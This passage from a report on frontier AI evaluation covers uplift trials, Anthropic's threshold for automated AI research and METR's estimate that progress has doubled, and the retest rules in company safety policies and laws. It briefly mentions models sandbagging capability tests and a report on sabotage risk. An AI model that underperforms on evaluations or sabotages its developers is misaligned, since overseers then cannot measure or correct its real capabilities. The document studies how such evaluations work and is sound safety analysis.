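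Trial results can go out of date as new models are released, however many participants a trial has. The guidelines advise researchers to use the same model version throughout a trial so that they know what caused any effect. Active Site instead gave participants GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out, which is closer to how people use AI but makes it less clear which models the result describes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest forecasting uplift for new models from the models' scores on ordinary tests, using an equation fitted to earlier trials. This would cost little, but the equation needs many comparable trials, and laboratory biology has only one sizable trial. It also depends on the written tests whose connection with laboratory success is in doubt.

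Keeping the control group from using AI is also difficult. Active Site had to block chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines, and four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using AI tools occasionally. Excluding those four from the analysis did not change the conclusions. Keeping a control group away from AI will get harder as AI spreads through ordinary software.

Participants' skill with AI is part of what an uplift trial measures. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. The trial gives little evidence that more practice would have raised the success rate, since neither heavier use nor more images predicted success in cell culture. A real attacker might be more persistent than a paid volunteer, and could use tools that other people build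 around a model months after its release. For reasons like these, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The tasks in these trials are also safe substitutes for the dangerous ones. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not require participants to join the steps into one project, so succeeding in the trial was easier than succeeding outside it. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to show that a substitute predicts performance on similar tasks, and suggest that it explain at least a quarter of the variation. A substitute could meet that minimum and still leave three quarters unexplained, and nobody can test whether it predicts performance on the dangerous task itself.

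Active Site's trial also included only novices, so it doesn't show how much a model would help a team of trained biologists, who would ask better questions and notice more of its mistakes. METR's post argues that researchers should start piloting trials with experts now, although experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

The same post proposes running large trials about every six months and using quick tests for the models released in between. Each trial would show how the quick scores related to what people could do with a model's help, though always for slightly older models. If a model proved more dangerous than expected, the developer could tighten its safeguards. The proposal doesn't work for open-weight models because nobody can recall them.

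## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that depends on how much AI speeds up a company's research. Anthropic worries that AI could accelerate its own development so much that all the other dangers in the policy would arrive very quickly. A laboratory can test how much AI helps novices by giving it to only half of them, but nobody can run a whole company twice, with and without AI, to measure the speedup.

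Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI systems that could significantly advance AI development in an October 2024 policy revision. In the same revision, it stopped using tests fixed in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels, one for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for dramatically accelerating AI progress. Since then the main evidence has changed from scores on automated tasks to the opinions of 16 employees, and then to an estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

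### Saturated tasks and sixteen employees

A model that fails most of a suite of AI research tasks probably can't replace a junior researcher. By November 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic could barely rely on this argument. *wunan's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a critic of the model's system card, who said that all of Anthropic's AI research tests were close to saturation and that heavy users of the model estimated their own speed-up at 2 times (the median) or over 3 times (the mean). The critic suspected that these figures were inflated, but found very little in the card to rule out a dramatic acceleration soon.

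In February 2026, with most of its evaluation suites saturated, Anthropic based its case for Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which METR shared with Anthropic in April, found serious problems with the survey. The lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 49% would have given the same answer. Five of the 16 at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five, and four then switched to the lowest answer, while the fifth never answered directly. It did not question the employees whose answers had implied low risk. Anthropic also told employees in the survey's opening line that it would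 use the survey to rule the threshold in or out.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months of use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence.

METR also objected that even an accurate answer to the survey question would have missed much of the danger. If AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction of research, the model would not have replaced its human colleagues, but progress could still be far faster.

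METR's own tests also couldn't establish an upper bound on Claude Mythos 5's abilities. In June, METR (2026) tried to find one using a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, and said afterwards that it would need to develop more hard tasks. It still judged Mythos 5 unlikely to be able to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) ran only a few tests itself and relied mainly on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

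### The definition of July 2026

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on July 8, 2026. The threshold covers automated research in any field where rapid progress could threaten international security, such as weapons or robotics, but for now Anthropic assesses only AI research. It will consider the threshold met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
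- AI progress has accelerated dramatically. Anthropic must observe or expect double the baseline rate, and automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The new rate of progress has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

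The second case answers METR's objection, since progress could double while people still directed the research. But Anthropic had trouble defining it and revised the wording in both April and July. The July change covers situations in which AI tools make progress much faster while other factors slow it down. For example, if the rate of progress would have halved without AI, and AI restored it, AI would in one sense have doubled progress. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the two effects might go on cancelling out, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

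An evaluator can therefore get different answers depending on whether they compare today's progress with past progress or with what they imagine progress would be today without AI. Only the comparison with the past has data for both cases, but it can miss a large contribution from AI if something else is slowing progress.

### Nine-fold, 81-fold and the speed of researchers

Anthropic explains "double the rate" with an example. In a baseline year, suppose the computing power used in training grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together they make a 9-fold gain in "effective" scale. A second such year multiplies the result by 9 again, so two baseline years bring

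9 × 9 = 81

and a company progressing at double the rate makes this 81-fold gain in one year. It would be a mistake to double the 9 and get 18. Gains of this kind multiply, so the rate of progress is the logarithm of the yearly gain, and the logarithm of 81 is twice that of 9.

The standard is more demanding than it sounds. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 81/3 = 27, which is 3³, or three years of algorithmic progress in one. Researchers must speed up by even more, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally. The rate of algorithmic progress is then proportional to the square root of labour, so tripling that rate with the same computing power takes nine times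 the labour.

The same assumptions give a formula for overall progress, relative to the baseline, when AI multiplies researchers' labour by L:

progress = (1 + √L) / 2

The 1 stands for computing power, which grows as before, and √L stands for algorithms. The table applies the formula to estimates that Anthropic's staff gave at different times and to the nine-fold speed-up that would double progress.

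| Speed-up of researchers | Where the figure comes from | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Median estimate by heavy users of Opus 4.5 | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | Staff estimate for Mythos | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | Needed to double progress | 2 times |
| 12 times | Informal staff polls, October 2026 | 2.2 times |

The model is crude, and Cotra's own estimate is that 4 to 9 times as much labour is needed when progress first doubles. She thinks the figure may now be about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and researchers need more and more help to keep up the pace.

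The staff estimates may not measure L at all. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes a fourfold speed-up to mean that AI is worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour, and considers a speed-up that large very unlikely. A reply on LessWrong, under *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more*, points out that most employees could be four times as fast without the company moving much faster, because another bottleneck would soon limit the work. For example, if a project needs six weeks of coding and four weeks of waiting for training runs, making the coding four times as fast cuts the total from ten weeks to five and a half, which is less than a twofold speed-up.

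Measures of output have the same weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter in mid-2026 as they did from 2021 to 2025. Anyone with the records could repeat that count, but it doesn't show how much of the code made models better.

### METR's estimate

METR tried to measure progress directly. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access went further than METR had expected, but that its staff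 did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

On November 5, METR published its judgment that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and METR said that a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. From October 2025, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative distributions fitted the data about equally well.

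The result also depends on the baseline. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which redraws METR's chart with other trend lines, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, so the earlier one must have been about 15. If Anthropic was unusually slow in that earlier period, as METR acknowledges it may have been, the ratio is too high for the policy's purpose. With an earlier rate of 18 points a year, the ratio would be 1.6. METR gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, and suggests that the gap may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

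A single large jump would also raise the average rate, but it would be a poor reason to expect further acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the public models alone are consistent with one jump when Mythos arrived and the old rate before and after it. He argues that this explanation no longer fits once the internal models are included. dprkay finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits quite well. Data from a few more models should help distinguish these possibilities, though outsiders will be able to test only the models Anthropic releases.

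METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the figure. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year.

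### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also compared its findings with Anthropic's public statements from August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the company's risk report from that month, in which Anthropic said its clearest evaluations had saturated and no longer registered gains in capability. Brinsa quotes another passage, in which Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

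METR read a private version that was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

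Both phrases are true of 1.97. But someone told only that the figure was below 2 could have imagined 1.3, and the difference matters because the threshold is 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning.

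In early November, in the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it amended the prospectus to say that it had met it. Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*), rather than on anything it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

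Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses the threshold for automated AI research. It is unclear whether this requirement applies if the company has met the threshold but none of its models has.

Cotra had argued on November 6 that the threshold "has already been crossed" on the observed figures alone. Her reading is reasonable, because METR's central estimate was about 2 and the policy requires only that automation be a plausible cause. But the interval for the index extends well below 2, and the policy compares progress with the fastest earlier period, which may not be the one METR used. Anthropic could act without settling either point because it relied on expectations.

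### Closer to the danger, further from outsiders

Anthropic now judges its models by the rate of AI progress, which is much closer to what it fears than task scores are. No suite of tasks could show that AI research as a whole was speeding up, and a model could saturate every suite without that happening. The rate of progress also reflects the scaffolds, tools and token budgets that staff actually use, so Anthropic doesn't have to guess how much a test setup has left out.

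Anthropic still relies on benchmarks, because the AECI is built from them. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. They also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, and it is uncertain how performance on such tasks relates to open-ended research.

To repeat METR's estimate, an outsider would need scores for models that Anthropic never released and the dates when staff began using them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one such model, which seemed more powerful than the best version of Mythos then available.

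The measure is also slow to show acceleration. At the doubled rate of 29 points a year, instead of 15, the index would be only about 3.5 points above the old trend after three months. In dprkay's reading of the chart, models that became available on the same date differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points, so a few months of real acceleration could look like an ordinary difference between two models. Publication adds more delay. If the models of July 15 had crossed the threshold, the public didn't hear that this was plausible until 16 weeks later. At double the old rate, Anthropic would by then have made more than seven months of baseline progress. Cotra worries that the acceleration will compound, in which case even more progress would happen during each later delay of the same length.

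The definition includes the words "or expect" because a company that waits for proof of doubling may have little time left to respond. But outsiders cannot check an expectation when it is announced. They could compare it with later results if Anthropic published the forecast with a date and a number.

In April, METR recommended that Anthropic report measures that give earlier warning, such as changes in algorithmic efficiency. By November, METR had seen estimates of algorithmic progress but could not publish them. Anthropic also redacted key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, to avoid helping other developers accelerate. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR and Anthropic's researchers could see the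 redacted evidence, but they remained very uncertain about how to interpret it.

Cotra had made the general case for publication in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to be clearly true or false. Evaluators, she says, should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Companies could then learn from one another's safety practices, scientists with no stake in the industry could help set standards, and readers could judge the quality of the evaluators' work. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable, and that METR, where she works, has not published everything behind its own investigations.

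Her argument is strongest on the last point. METR disclosed that a team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict had checked this person's work. Readers can take the disclosure into account, but they can't check how METR reasoned from the redacted evidence to its 80% figure.

Her first benefit is harder to apply here. She was writing mainly about how companies keep AI under control, and it helps everyone if competitors copy good safety practices. If they copied the methods that made Anthropic's research twice as fast, they would bring on the acceleration the threshold is supposed to warn of. That is a good reason to withhold the methods, and perhaps some of the intermediate measures that would reveal them, but a much weaker reason to withhold a summary figure. A competitor could learn almost nothing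 about Anthropic's methods from the number 1.97, while the public would have learned from it in August how close the company was to its threshold.

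## When safety policies and laws require a new test

A company can keep citing an old test result until something, usually its own safety policy, requires a new test. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve such policies. Those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all call for new tests when a company has a new or much improved model. They are much less definite about retesting the same model when the setup improves, although a larger token budget alone raised AISI's estimate of the best hacking horizon sevenfold.

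### What triggers a new test

The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April.

| Change | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | New risk analysis if the public model is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed | Tests for every frontier model it plans to release | Full assessment before the first outside release |
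| More training | No fixed amount | No fixed amount, but updates with unexpectedly large gains count | Quick check after each round of post-training, then a full assessment if the gain is large enough |
| Elapsed time | Risk Report every three to six months | No fixed interval | No fixed interval |
| Better elicitation | No trigger | Reassessment "as needed" | More frequent tests if progress makes the safety buffer too small |
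| New tools or wider access | No trigger | Significant changes, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights | Monitoring after release may lead to a reassessment |
| Internal use | Analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Tests for internal agents that substantially advance the frontier | Review of high-risk internal uses once a model reaches certain levels |

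Anthropic relies mainly on scheduled Risk Reports, which cover every model in public use, whether or not the company has released anything new. Each report must describe the evaluations of those models and their results, but the evaluations don't have to be recent, so a report published in November could rely on a test from January. The policy's other triggers apply when Anthropic determines that a model is significantly more capable or more dangerous than earlier ones. Anthropic would normally determine this through testing, so these triggers work only if the existing tests can still detect the improvement.

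OpenAI's list is the only one of the three that names specific changes outside the model. OpenAI will test again if it lets customers fine-tune a model, publishes the weights or adds significant features, provided the change means its earlier report no longer reasonably applies. OpenAI makes all of these changes itself. For changes made by others, such as a published scaffold that makes the model much better at hacking, OpenAI has promised only to keep watching for new elicitation techniques and to reassess its tests as needed.

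OpenAI also calls for "periodic deeper dives", such as work by human experts or laboratory studies, to validate its automated tests, but it doesn't say how often. If a model scores below the indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action. This makes the deeper check easiest to skip when OpenAI would need it most, after an outdated test has given a dangerous model a low score.

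Google DeepMind uses a limited check to decide whether a model needs a full assessment. After each round of *post-training*, the training that follows a model's initial training, the company compares the new version with the last one it fully assessed. It looks at general benchmarks and features such as the model's size, and may rerun some automated danger tests. It does a full assessment if the gain could "materially undermine" the reasons for considering the model acceptable. This saves effort, but a model could get much better at one dangerous skill while its general scores barely changed, especially if the benchmarks were close to saturation.

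### What the policies ask of a test

All three companies are clearer about when to run a test than about what makes one good. OpenAI is the most explicit about elicitation. It wants its tests to show roughly everything the attackers it has in mind could get the model to do. It mentions validity when it discusses sandbagging, and proposes either finding an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or using a conservative upper bound on the model's capabilities.

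Google DeepMind tries to allow for better setups in advance. It tests with "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" to imitate the systems people are likely to build with the model. For AI research, it argues it can also use evidence about how much its models speed up its own work, because it doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than it does. That reasoning fails for hacking and biology, where an attacker may put far more work into eliciting a skill than the company does.

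The word "elicitation" appears only in the changelog of Anthropic's current policy. The policy requires "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, and outside reviewers must know how evaluations can mislead. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires that another team be able to reproduce a result. Without such a rule, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change in a score comes from the model or the setup. However, the rule would not have prevented most of the failures described so far, since the scores were often repeatable.

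### The numbers Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was much more specific. It called for tests every three months, set aside 1% of compute for elicitation, and required a sixfold buffer in scale between the tested model and the threshold. A sixfold buffer covers about ten months of growth if *effective compute*, which combines computing power with better algorithms, grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example of baseline progress.

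In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not fully kept to these rules. Its latest tests had finished three days late. Some had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk.

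Anthropic changed all three rules that month. The interval between tests became a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Anthropic said that testing every three months had forced its teams to test often instead of testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. It replaced the 1% rule and the sixfold buffer with general requirements to match the effort it expected from attackers and to estimate informally how much further research would add. It said that specific methods "may become outdated when new research developments are introduced".

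The current policy no longer includes the fourfold and six-month rule either, and the changelog gives no specific reason. Risk Reports, which appear at least every six months, only partly replace it, because the old rule could also require a test sooner if progress sped up. At ninefold growth a year, effective compute takes seven and a half months to grow fourfold, so the six-month limit would come first. If the same ninefold growth took six months, the pace named in Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, compute would trigger a test after less than four months. A six-month gap between Risk Reports would allow the full ninefold increase.

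Compute triggers can miss large improvements in capability. OpenAI pointed out in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities without as much training as before. A model can improve a great deal while its training compute hardly changes, and it can improve further if its users let it spend more tokens. The six-month part of Anthropic's old rule covered the first kind of improvement, because it applied however little compute the company had added.

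OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) required a different kind of retest, in which the company ran the same evaluations on a model before and after adding safeguards. It could release the model only if the second result was "medium" or lower. To find the "worst known case" before safeguards, it also tested versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question. In 2025 OpenAI stopped rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model, which it called a "flawed approach", and began to assess each safeguard separately. The change makes sense because a low score with the safeguards on reveals little about how hard they are to break.

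### What the laws add

Anthropic describes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as starting to require developers of the most capable models to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. In February 2026, it wrote that discussions of safety at the federal level in the United States had yet to gain "meaningful traction".

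OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with the European and Californian rules. This is one developer's interpretation, and a regulator might interpret the rules differently. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will reassess a model's risks and update its report on the model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting those risks has been "materially undermined". It gives three examples: further post-training that changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations in OpenAI's systems that increase the risk, and a serious incident. The examples don't include a new scaffold built by an outsider, though the general wording could cover one.

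OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary in any of three cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

The first exception could easily defeat the purpose of the six-monthly check. If "capabilities" means what the model could do in last year's setup, an unchanged model never needs an update. If it means what people can now get the model to do, OpenAI has to test the model again to find out. OpenAI says it "may" run "lighter-touch" evaluations to help decide whether an update is needed, but doesn't commit to running them.

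*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, mentions that SB 53 also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. Reporting every quarter gives a company a regular chance to notice that a test is out of date. As with Anthropic's Risk Reports, though, a recent report may contain old evidence.

The legal rules also set a lower bar for harm. OpenAI's compliance document covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the company's own policy covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Yet for hacking and biology, the compliance document's two upper risk tiers repeat the policy's High and Critical definitions almost word for word. A model might be able to help cause a billion-dollar loss well before it reached a capability level chosen with much larger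 disasters in mind. If so, the same test scores give OpenAI a smaller safety margin under the law than under its own policy.

### How a better setup uses up a safety margin

Companies leave a margin below a threshold so that a model doesn't cross it between two tests. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" a little below its critical levels for this purpose. OpenAI applies "appropriate safety margins" and says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

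For time horizons, the margin can be converted into months. If T is the threshold, h the measured horizon and D the doubling time, the model line will reach the threshold in

D × log₂(T/h)

months. If a better setup multiplies the measured horizon by k, the time left falls to

D × (log₂(T/h) − log₂ k)

AISI's sevenfold rise is about 2.8 doublings (log₂ 7). At 4.7 months per doubling, the larger token budget uses up about 13 months of margin.

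This figure is only illustrative, because its two inputs come from different token budgets. The sevenfold rise compares 2.5 million tokens with 50 million, while AISI estimated the 4.7-month doubling time at 2.5 million. AISI found a trend about 60% steeper with the larger budget. If the doubling time is correspondingly shorter, at about 2.9 months, the same rise accounts for a loss of only about eight months. Either loss is longer than the six months between two of Anthropic's reports.

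Suppose a policy sets its hacking threshold at a horizon of 16 hours. With the small budget, the best models have a horizon of about two hours, so they are three doublings, or 14 months, from the threshold, and testing every six months would seem frequent enough. With the large budget, the same models have a horizon of about 14 hours and are less than a month from the threshold.

The company could allow for such changes by setting its alert lower. With six months between tests and a doubling time of 4.7 months, horizons grow by a factor of about 2.4 from one test to the next, so an alert at 6.6 hours would be enough if the setup never improved. To allow for a sevenfold gain from the setup as well, the company would have to divide the critical level by 17 and set the alert at 57 minutes. Google DeepMind's glossary describes its alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the critical levels,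 which suggests a gap much smaller than a factor of 17.

However, a permanent margin of that size would be excessive. Testers who use 50 million tokens have already captured that gain, and the next improvement to the setup will probably be smaller. METR's new tasks raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%, which equals less than three months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. An alert at 57 minutes would also go off so early that staff might learn to ignore it. It makes more sense to test with a generous setup and keep a moderate margin for improvements that nobody has thought of yet.

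Google DeepMind can also move an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, if it decides that the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable when the original threshold was too cautious, but it means that outsiders who see a model cross a threshold cannot predict what the company will do next.

### Fixed thresholds and argued cases

Much of the public dispute about these policies is over how much a company should commit to in advance. A fixed test with a fixed score is easy to check and hard to reinterpret when the result is inconvenient. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has instead called for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, based on the best evidence available at the time.

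Anthropic's experience supports both sides. The company says its old policy pushed it to build stronger safeguards, including better filters against requests for help with biological weapons. It also says preset capability levels turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and gives biology as its example of a "zone of ambiguity". In 2024, Anthropic had objected that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too conservative.

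Fixed thresholds can also distort the conclusion drawn from a test. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic argued its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would require very costly protections or even a pause. If a test leaves room for interpretation, that incentive could affect the conclusion even if nobody falsifies a score.

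Williams and Freund were at first most worried that Anthropic had dropped its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, though they had already doubted that the company would pause. They write that under the new system Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework". They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return.

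They came to view the new policy more favourably as they studied it. They approve of the Risk Reports, which cover some internal models and explain why Anthropic decided to proceed, and they think it "better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that won't be followed". The old promise was also weaker than many people believed, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors did not match them. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the update, expects some readers to miss the feeling of "binding ourselves to the mast", but also notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy.

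The timing of one change helps explain the distrust. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower threshold for AI research, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, its new policy removed that threshold and kept only a version of the higher one. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to the detailed safety case that crossing the lower threshold would have required. Anthropic may have been right that the threshold was unworkable, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. But a reader who suspected that the company would change a threshold when a model came close to it had no way to rule that out.

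An argued case depends heavily on who judges it. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Outside review is required only for some heavily redacted reports, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request it.

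### A fixed threshold in practice

OpenAI's policy combines fixed scores with judgement, and critics have also found it too loose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a response to the 2025 version, welcomes the clearer account of how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objects that OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

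One of the strictest rules in OpenAI's policy applied to models with Critical hacking ability. It required the company to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that the Astra model had this ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold.

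The threshold probably contributed to these costs, but OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face incident, so it is hard to know what the threshold would have achieved alone. The policy specified when OpenAI should act but not which safeguards it would need. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress eleven days after the warning about Astra.

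The threshold itself had also changed. In 2023, one way for a model to count as Critical was to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. The 2025 version requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems". The newer wording is easier to meet, and OpenAI might have concluded that Astra did not meet the older one. This revision made the policy more cautious, but a company could also raise a threshold.

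A company can decide in advance when to test without also fixing which test to use or what score counts as dangerous. Anthropic objects to preset levels mostly because they fix tests and scores. It complained that the three-month testing interval was too short, but gave no specific reason for dropping the six-month one. Outsiders can also check whether a company met a deadline more easily than they can check an argument. Anthropic already commissions a yearly outside review of whether it follows its main procedures, and a reviewer could easily confirm that a test took place by the deadline in an up-to-date setup.

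A deadline doesn't change when an important new scaffold comes out. OpenAI's compliance document describes a more promising approach. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its justification might no longer hold. If it published those conditions, and they included a better scaffold or a cheaper way to run long attacks, people outside the company could tell it when a new test was due.

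## How to check whether an old test still works

Rerunning an old test in the same setup does little to resolve doubts raised by a deadline or a new scaffold, because the score will probably be the same. Evaluators need to know whether the score still supports the conclusion they draw from it. Psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1950s, because intelligence and anxiety, like capabilities, can't be observed directly.

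### Validity in psychology

An employer can easily check a hiring test by comparing applicants' scores with how well they later do the job. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with the harder case, in which no outside measure is fully adequate. The test's developer then needs a theory, which Cronbach and Meehl called a *nomological network*, that predicts how what the test measures relates to other traits and to things people can observe. In one of their examples, scores on a test of anxiety should rise with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam, and should have little to do with social class. A correct prediction supports both the theory and the test. If a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment.

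A stable score can count for or against a test, depending on what the theory predicts. If the theory is that people get more out of a model as their tools improve, a hacking score that stays the same despite better tools is evidence against the test. Cronbach and Meehl thought a retest after a deliberate change was more informative than a plain retest, and gave coaching as an example. Coaching that improves both a pupil's schoolwork and test score supports the test as a measure of ability, while coaching that improves only the score suggests the test is a poor measure. Similarly, if a scaffold raises a model's score on practice puzzles but doesn't help it against a realistic network, that reveals a weakness in the puzzles as a test.

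Cronbach and Meehl also wrote that one does not validate a test, "but only a principle for making inferences". Later writers made this idea central to validity theory. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, reduced validation to stating the claims behind a particular interpretation or use of the scores and then evaluating them. *On Validity*, by Lauwaert, describes this as a move from checking separate kinds of validity to building a single argument.

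Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" now covers two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether people should use it for a given purpose. The distinction is useful for safety policies because a test might measure hacking skill accurately while the policy's threshold is in the wrong place, and a better test would not fix that.

AI evaluators are borrowing from psychology, where researchers have often ignored their own field's advice on validating tests. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers measure construct validity the way Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular psychological measures are.

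### Comparing two versions of a test

A test has *measurement invariance* if test-takers with the same ability get the same score on average, whatever group they belong to. In symbols,

E(S | θ, g) = E(S | θ)

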